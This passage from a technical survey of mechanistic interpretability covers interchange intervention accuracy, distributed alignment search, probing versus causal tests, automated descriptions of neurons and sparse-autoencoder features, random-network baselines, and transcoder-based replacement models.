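$$a - b - 0.99a - 0.99b = 0.01a - 1.99b,$$

which is positive when $a > 199b$. The algorithm therefore fails once one gap is more than 199 times the other non-zero gap. For the input 1, 0, 200, 0, both pairs are unequal and the right answer is yes, but the network computes 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means no. With whole numbers from 0 to 199 this can never happen. With four random numbers between 0 and 1, it happens about once in 150 inputs. Few descriptions of trained networks have a range of validity that anyone can calculate like this.

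### Scoring an imperfect match

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a set $D$ of base and source inputs $(b, s)$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output on } b \text{ with values from } s = \text{algorithm's output on } b \text{ with values from } s\big],$$

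where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the rate at which the two outputs agree.

IIA is one measure of approximate abstraction. In the general definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the researcher chooses a way to compare the two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. These choices can change whether a network counts as matching an algorithm. On random numbers between 0 and 1, the network above has an IIA of about 99.3% for swaps of $B_1$, but the match would fail under a measure based on the worst case.

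The score also needs a baseline. If the chosen units have no effect on the output, swapping them doesn't change the base answer, and the score is the share of swaps that should make no difference, which is about half on a balanced yes-or-no task. For this reason, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, focus particularly on swaps that should change the output.

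### Why the activations often need rotating

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own units. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 and 1. Its two hidden units are

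$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. This happens only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose a researcher aligns $x_1$ with $h_1$ and $x_2$ with $h_2$. With 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 1 as the source input, replacing the base's first value with the source's should give "1 and 1", which is true. But $h_1$ on the source is 0.60 and $h_2$ on the base is 0.94, so the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs "false". The alignment fails even though the network makes no mistakes on the task.

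The cause is that each unit mixes both inputs. The hidden layer holds the two inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = x_2.$$

Swapping $y_1$ and then undoing the rotation changes the hidden units to 0.60 and 1.28. The sum is then 0.08 and the output is "true", as the algorithm requires. The variable is a direction in activation space, as features often are.

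Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such rotations in trained networks. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes an algorithm, picks a layer of the network and decides how many dimensions, $k$, each variable may occupy.
2. The algorithm supplies the training data. Each example has a base input, a source input and the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. The network processes both inputs, giving activations $h_b$ and $h_s$. A rotation matrix $R$ turns both into new coordinates. The program copies $k$ coordinates from the source into the base, undoes the rotation and lets the network finish its forward pass.
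4. If the output differs from the algorithm's answer, gradient descent adjusts $R$. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
5. The researcher measures IIA with the finished rotation, preferably on pairs that the search has not used.

With a single dimension, the swap in step 3 reduces to

$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a direction of length 1. The base activation takes on the source's value along $r$ and keeps its own values in every perpendicular direction.

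In step 1, the researcher has to try different values of $k$ by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a method that learns how many dimensions each variable needs, and applies it to the language model Alpaca. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how language models handle pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Llama does arithmetic with cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week.

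Restricting the search to rotations partly reflects an assumption that networks store variables as directions. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so it can read a direction that spans several units as easily as a single unit. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that instead store a symbol's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, but they know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map. Some restriction is necessary, because arbitrary maps can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

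### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as the objects. The network solved the task perfectly, even for vectors it had not seen in training. They compared three algorithms that all give the right answers. Before the final step, one computes both equalities, one computes only the left equality, and one just stores the identity of the first object.

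In the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equalities. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached at most 0.73. The algorithm that stores the first object's identity never scored above 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. For the algorithm with both equalities, the best score fell to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third.

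These figures are the best of three runs and come from the same data that trained the rotation, so they are somewhat favourable to the method. As a check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which solve the task only at chance. IIA did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because some of the many random directions happened to work. A high score in a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence unless it holds up on new pairs.

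Even a perfect score does not always show what a location encodes. Another experiment tested BERT, an early transformer, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and negating both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation. DAS matched the algorithm to BERT's ninth layer with an IIA of 1.00.

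They then split the part of the activation that supposedly held the entailment relation, and it separated almost perfectly, with an IIA of 0.98, into one piece for each word's identity. At that point BERT stored something like "taxi" and "car" and had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words. The same check on the hierarchical equality network gave an IIA of only 0.51, so that network does seem to store "same" or "different" without the objects.

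### What a middling score can hide

A score between chance and perfect is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong on every input, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others.

Li and colleagues found a case of the latter kind. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to evaluate statements of the form "(p and q) or r", and it reached 99.7% accuracy. DAS found a place in the seventh layer that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

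To see where the match held, the researchers linked two inputs if swaps in both directions gave the predicted results. They then looked for groups of inputs with at least 98% of the possible links. The largest group consisted mostly of inputs where "p and q" was false. For those inputs the answer is r, so a feature that tracks only r looks the same as one that tracks the answer.

A short calculation supports this explanation. If the location holds only r, and p, q and r are each true half the time, a swap fails when r is false in the source and "p and q" differs between the two inputs. This happens with probability 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, so the expected IIA is 81%, close to the observed 78%. Swaps would always work within either group but only half the time between groups.

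The groups also helped Li and colleagues find a better algorithm. When they added "p and q" as a separate variable, DAS found a nearly perfect match for it at a later token. They also trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to, which helps a user judge when to trust the description. Whether the description also holds for kinds of input not included in the search is a separate question.

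### Reading information out and showing that the network uses it

Probing is a much more common way to look for variables. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those activations, but the network may not use it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output copies the middle unit. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but an interchange intervention shows that this unit has no effect on the output. If the network added $i$ and $j$ in the first unit and then added $k$, running it on 1, 2, 3 with that unit's value replaced by its value from 4, 5, 6 would give 9 + 3 = 12, but the output is still 6.

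The unused units still predict the output, since the values of the first and last always add up to it. A description based on them would correctly predict the output of every ordinary run but get the mechanism wrong, so it would fail only when predicting the effects of interventions.

Probes can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the property in question. Barez and colleagues note that a probe for parts of speech may detect word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe may also memorise which words go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks, in which each word gets a random label. A probe can do well on these tasks only by memorising the labels.

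Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to represent the property incorrectly. Probing tests only whether the part carries the information, while interchange interventions also test whether the network uses it. Interchange interventions can also produce errors on purpose, for instance by setting $B_2$ to "different" when the last two objects are the same.

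Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied both methods to BERT on a harder task about logical relations between sentences. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, even after correcting for a control task, but interchange interventions worked at only a few locations.

Information can also affect the output where a probe barely detects it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count up to ten black shapes, which it did perfectly, and compared images with one and two shapes. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from the activations at individual shapes' positions. Yet copying one shape's activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contained that shape. In the final layers, probes recovered the count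 from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations there had no effect.

Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that attention moves the count out of these positions in the middle layers and no longer reads them in later layers. The patterns held across 20 image pairs, but when there were more shapes, the swaps often shifted the answer only part of the way to the right count.

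Larger language models show similar gaps. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions that reveal a word's parent category also control the model's predictions. The directions did both fairly well in two Llama models, but in Qwen3 14B they had little control over the output, even though they often revealed the category reasonably well.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that predicts "true" or "false" from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, then ranks the features by how well they align with the probe and by how strongly they affect the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating the same number of features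 that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. This mainly changed the probe's predictions. Ablating even the shared features left most outputs unchanged, so the model probably relies on more than these features to tell true from false.

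## Predicting when a feature is active from a description in words

Distributed alignment search starts from a variable that a researcher has already named, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces features without names. There are usually between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each feature in a few words, then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active. The same test works for neurons.

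### From example passages to a score

The test has four steps:

1. A program runs the network on a large body of text and collects passages that activate the feature.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A second language model, the scorer, receives the description and some new text, but not the activations. It predicts where the feature is active.
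4. The program compares the predictions with the real activations.

Suppose a feature responds to citrus fruit, and the explainer describes it as "fruit". The scorer predicts the feature's activity, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each word in "She squeezed lemons and limes over the apple slices".

| Word | Real activation | Prediction from "fruit" | Prediction from "citrus fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
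| lemons | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| limes | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| apple | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| each of the other six words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions from "fruit" correlate with the real activations at 0.75, and those from "citrus fruit" at 0.99. The AUC-ROC is 0.93 for "fruit" and 1 for "citrus fruit". With "fruit", the scorer correctly ranks 12 of the 14 pairs of an active and an inactive word and ties on the two that involve "apple", and each tie counts as half.

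Simulation, or predicting a feature's activation on every token, takes a lot of compute. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe two methods that need less in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In detection, the scorer identifies which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer is given passages with some tokens marked and determines whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

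Kim and colleagues point out that these methods can disagree about the same description. They add that a score can be low either because the feature has no coherent pattern or because the explainer missed it. For example, a feature that responds to the misspellings "freind", "adress" and "recieve" has a clear pattern, but an explainer that looks only for a shared topic will miss it.

### OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

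*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test at OpenAI. The team used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions by simulation. Most scores were low. About 1,000 descriptions, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports that neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. When the OpenAI team searched that layer for easily described directions that combine many neurons, the directions it found averaged 0.718.

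Part of the problem was the explainer, GPT-4. OpenAI found that it wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them. Larger explainers also did better, though Bau Lab describes this improvement as slow. Scores fell sharply as the network under study got larger.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to a concept and on no others. Such a claim can fail in two ways, which a single correlation does not distinguish. If the description is "fruit", a neuron that stays inactive on apples gives a false positive, because the description wrongly predicts activity. A neuron that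 is also active on yellow paint gives a false negative.

They also tested whether each neuron causally affects how the model processes the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. A description could therefore get a good simulation score and still be wrong about many inputs.

### Choosing the inactive examples

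A detection test reveals false positives only if it includes texts that could cause them. Suppose one passage in 100 mentions fruit and one in 1,000 mentions citrus fruit. A test for a citrus feature uses 50 passages that activate it and 50 random passages that do not. Given the overly broad description "fruit", the scorer correctly flags all the active passages. Fewer than one in 100 of the inactive passages mention other fruit, so the scorer's expected accuracy is about 99.5%.

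If all 50 inactive passages mention other fruit, accuracy with the same description drops to 50%, which is no better than guessing. On ordinary text, nine out of ten of the scorer's flags based on that description would be wrong.

Simulation has the same weakness. Adding the sentence "Pears, plums and cherries ripen late in cold years" to the earlier example lowers the correlation for the description "fruit" from 0.75 to 0.49, while "citrus fruit" stays at 0.99.

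*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, ranks the evidence for a feature's description. It classes a label that fits a few selected examples as weak evidence, and correct predictions on new active and inactive examples as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples, inactive texts that closely resemble the active ones, and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar features.

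### When one description fits many features

That last requirement is often hard to meet. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 SAE features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 places across the two models. The experts' notes suggest that these features differed, with some responding to plurals in algebra and others to plurals in scientific writing or in several languages.

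McCann also measured the overlap in bits. Picking out one feature from 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely features.

The problem is probably worse in this sample than it would be among randomly chosen features. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, and McCann acknowledges that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual area. Features in different layers may also share a label because the network carries the same information forward. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap at least as much, but has not tested this.

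Shared labels do little harm if the aim is to predict activity, since "plural nouns" may predict all 101 features fairly well. They matter more when someone claims that a model uses "the plural noun feature" for a task, because the label does not identify a single feature. Ordinary detection scores cannot reveal this problem, because two features with the same label get the same score if they are active on the same test passages.

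McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature with its neighbours, the features that are often active on the same texts. The scorer sees one passage that activates only the target feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the one that fits the description better. For example, if a citrus feature has a neighbour that responds to berries, the description "fruit" fits both passages equally well and scores about 0.5, while "citrus fruit" scores close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary detection score. McCann has not yet tried it with a language model as the scorer.

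### Features in networks with random weights

An accurate description of a feature does not show that the network learned it. Heap and colleagues ran the whole procedure on transformers with random weights. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- a copy in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced all the weights
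- a copy that kept the trained embeddings and output matrix but had random weights everywhere else
- the model as it was before training began
- a control with trained weights in which each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared

They trained SAEs on each version, usually with 100 million tokens, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

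A network with random weights can have describable features because it still responds consistently to its input. If "lemon" always has the same embedding, it produces similar activations each time, and an SAE can find a feature that is active on "lemon". The description "the word lemon" is then correct and predicts well when the feature is active. The control scores low because it removes this consistency.

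Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores had missed by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random models, features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every layer. The description scores did not reflect this difference because even a very simple feature scores well if its description predicts its activity accurately.

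The result does not hold everywhere. Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers found clear differences between trained and random networks, both in one-layer language models and in chess-playing models. The result still shows that a trained network's score should be compared with a random network's. Other researchers keep the trained network and randomise parts of the SAE, which tests a different source of misleading scores.

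*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that probing and even some causal analyses, like SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against a specific alternative. For an SAE feature, one alternative is that it simply responds to a particular token.

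### The case for describing single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed too hard to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so it cannot give each feature its own neuron.

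Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues show this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, measured as $-\log p$ for the correct token, is

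$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the network does not represent extra features as combinations of neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Counting whole neurons would give a lower figure than 90%, because a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two poles with one job each.

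The figures from 2023 were far lower. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These numbers come from different models and different tests, so the rise to 90% is not progress on a single scale. Cammarata also warns that the new figure depends on how many weak activations you include and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to the hats his supporters wear.

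Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Part of the argument against superposition comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata changed the model's architecture but not its size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Under superposition, neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things because the model has too few neurons, so this change should not have removed the mixtures. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine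 unrelated things.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later ran more direct tests at Goodfire, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. A language model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the inactive passages were random text. Random text is an easy comparison, as the fruit example shows, so this accuracy doesn't measure how often the descriptions are too broad.

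Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is more demanding. They ablated a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, and measured how much this repaired the model's predictions. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. The descriptions therefore captured much of the neuron's activity that affects the output, at least where the neuron was strongly active. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

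In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. They interpreted these lists with the J-lens, a method that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

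One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the topics that activate it, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". An automated description of the neuron's activity did not mention the name.

This evidence weakens the case for superposition among neurons but does not rule it out in the residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 neurons, which all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another in that space, so the output directions of many neurons must overlap. If most neurons have distinct functions rather than duplicating one another, the stream can represent them all only through superposition.

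Neurons may be practical units of study whether or not the residual stream uses superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits.

### From activity to behaviour

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful set of features: people should be able to say when each feature is active, they should be able to say what effect it has on later layers, and the features together should account for a significant part of what their own layer does. A high description score is evidence for the first condition only. In a network with random weights, someone may be able to predict exactly when the "lemon" feature is active and still be unable to predict the network's next token.

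The same gap exists in a trained network. Someone who knows that the citrus feature has a strength of 8 on "lemons" still can't predict whether the next word will be "and", because that depends on how the feature changes the logits and on everything else active at the same time. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also suggests a baseline, which is to ask whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

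Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a prediction might have to combine a very large number of descriptions. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, and they did not ablate the one MLP that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

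## Replacing the full state with features and measuring what is lost

The neuron experiments used the rise in a model's loss to decide how many neurons to keep. The same measure can test a whole dictionary of features. An experimenter runs a prompt up to some layer, replaces the activation there with an SAE's reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers. If the features capture everything the later layers use, the model's predictions stay the same.

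### Loss recovered

Researchers usually report the result as a percentage. Let $L$ be the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{sub}}$ its loss after the substitution, and $L_0$ its loss when zeros take the place of the activation. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{sub}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

A score of 100% means that the substitution did no harm, and 0% means that it was as bad as deleting the activation.

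Setting the whole residual stream to zero is a weak baseline because it removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text. This makes $L_0$ so high that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose the normal loss is 2, zeros raise it to 12, and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The SAE then recovers 98.2% of the loss. If the baseline were instead a simple model with a loss of 4, the same reconstruction would score 91%.

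A real SAE got the higher of these scores. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeros. They consider this number misleading and prefer to measure the computation needed to train a model with the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the substituted activations was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

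A perfect score would not guarantee a useful description either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own feature, which would reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time but explain nothing. They therefore also tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small, setting the features' values from simple descriptions of them (short token patterns with wildcards). The model then predicted text better than it did with an account based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which is a weak baseline.

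### The structure of the error

The SAE's error is the part of $h$ it fails to reconstruct, $e = h - \hat h$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies whether bigger SAEs would eventually remove this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

Some of the error should come from features that the SAE has not learned yet. Suppose it lacks a feature with unit direction $\phi$ and strength $\alpha$. If $\phi$ is nearly perpendicular to the other active features, then $\alpha \approx \phi\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation, and the missing feature contributes about $(\phi\cdot h)\,\phi$ to the error. This contribution is linear in $h$, so a linear regression from $h$ to the error should predict it.

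The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and a linear regression usually explained 70% to 95% of the variation in size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the regression cannot predict "nonlinear error". In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same number of active features had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If that trend continues, adding features will never remove the nonlinear error. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points harder to describe. These differences between the two parts are small, and the experiment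 used only one original SAE. A better procedure for choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly but barely changed the nonlinear part.

The model uses what the SAE leaves out. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The error also gets in the way of experiments that edit features. If an experimenter changes one feature and inserts the edited reconstruction, the output changes partly because of the edit and partly because the error has gone. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to add only the change to the original activation:

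$$h' = h + W_d(f' - f),$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. With no edit, the activation stays exactly as it was. The cost is that the unexplained part of the activation goes on influencing the output, so a successful edit says nothing about how complete the features are.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Earlier comparisons applied SAEs to networks with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They trained most of their SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared ordinary SAEs with three partly randomised versions. The first had fixed random feature directions. The second started with random directions, and training could adjust each one as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The third had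 a fixed random encoder, so training could not choose which patterns activate each feature.

The table gives the results for one common SAE design with about 160 active features per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
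| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Finding a concept" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature to detect a concept such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing scores 0.5. "Editing a fact" tests whether swapping some features changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

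Automated descriptions scored almost as well for the near-random version of the SAE (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). The test used random text as its inactive examples, so it would have missed many descriptions that were too broad.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions "match" the trained SAE, which slightly overstates their results. Their headline figures use the best random version for each test, and no single version does well on all of them. Over three training runs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for finding concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing facts. Training clearly helps, but a score of 0.7 on one of these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features, because a partly random SAE can get nearly the same score.

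Training still had plenty of room to align the near-random version's features with something real. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, reduced the variance explained to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68. That editing score is still close to the trained SAE's, and it is harder to attribute to alignment learned in training.

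They also made artificial activations from known features, so that they could check whether the SAEs found them. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9%.

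When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the others found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common true feature was active on about one input in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. With that spread, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning any rare ones. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its handicapped versions again came close to the trained one.

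### From replacing activations to replacing computations

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network but not how the next MLP transforms it. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but describes that transformation by predicting the MLP's output from its input.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Swapping every MLP for a transcoder produces a replacement model, a copy of the network that uses features in place of MLP neurons.

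In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built replacement models with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If several layers of the original network strengthen the same feature in turn, the transcoder can represent it once instead of many times. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

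The best replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The models disagree partly because errors accumulate. Each transcoder was trained on the original network's activations, but in the replacement model it receives the slightly inaccurate outputs of the transcoders before it.

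To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors by measuring the difference between each transcoder's output and the original on that prompt, then adding it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the match depends on adding back what the transcoders missed.

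With all this fixed, influences between features become simple sums. A source feature with activation $a_s$, connected to a target feature by a weight $w_{s\to t}$, contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to the target's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, and often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows to interpret.

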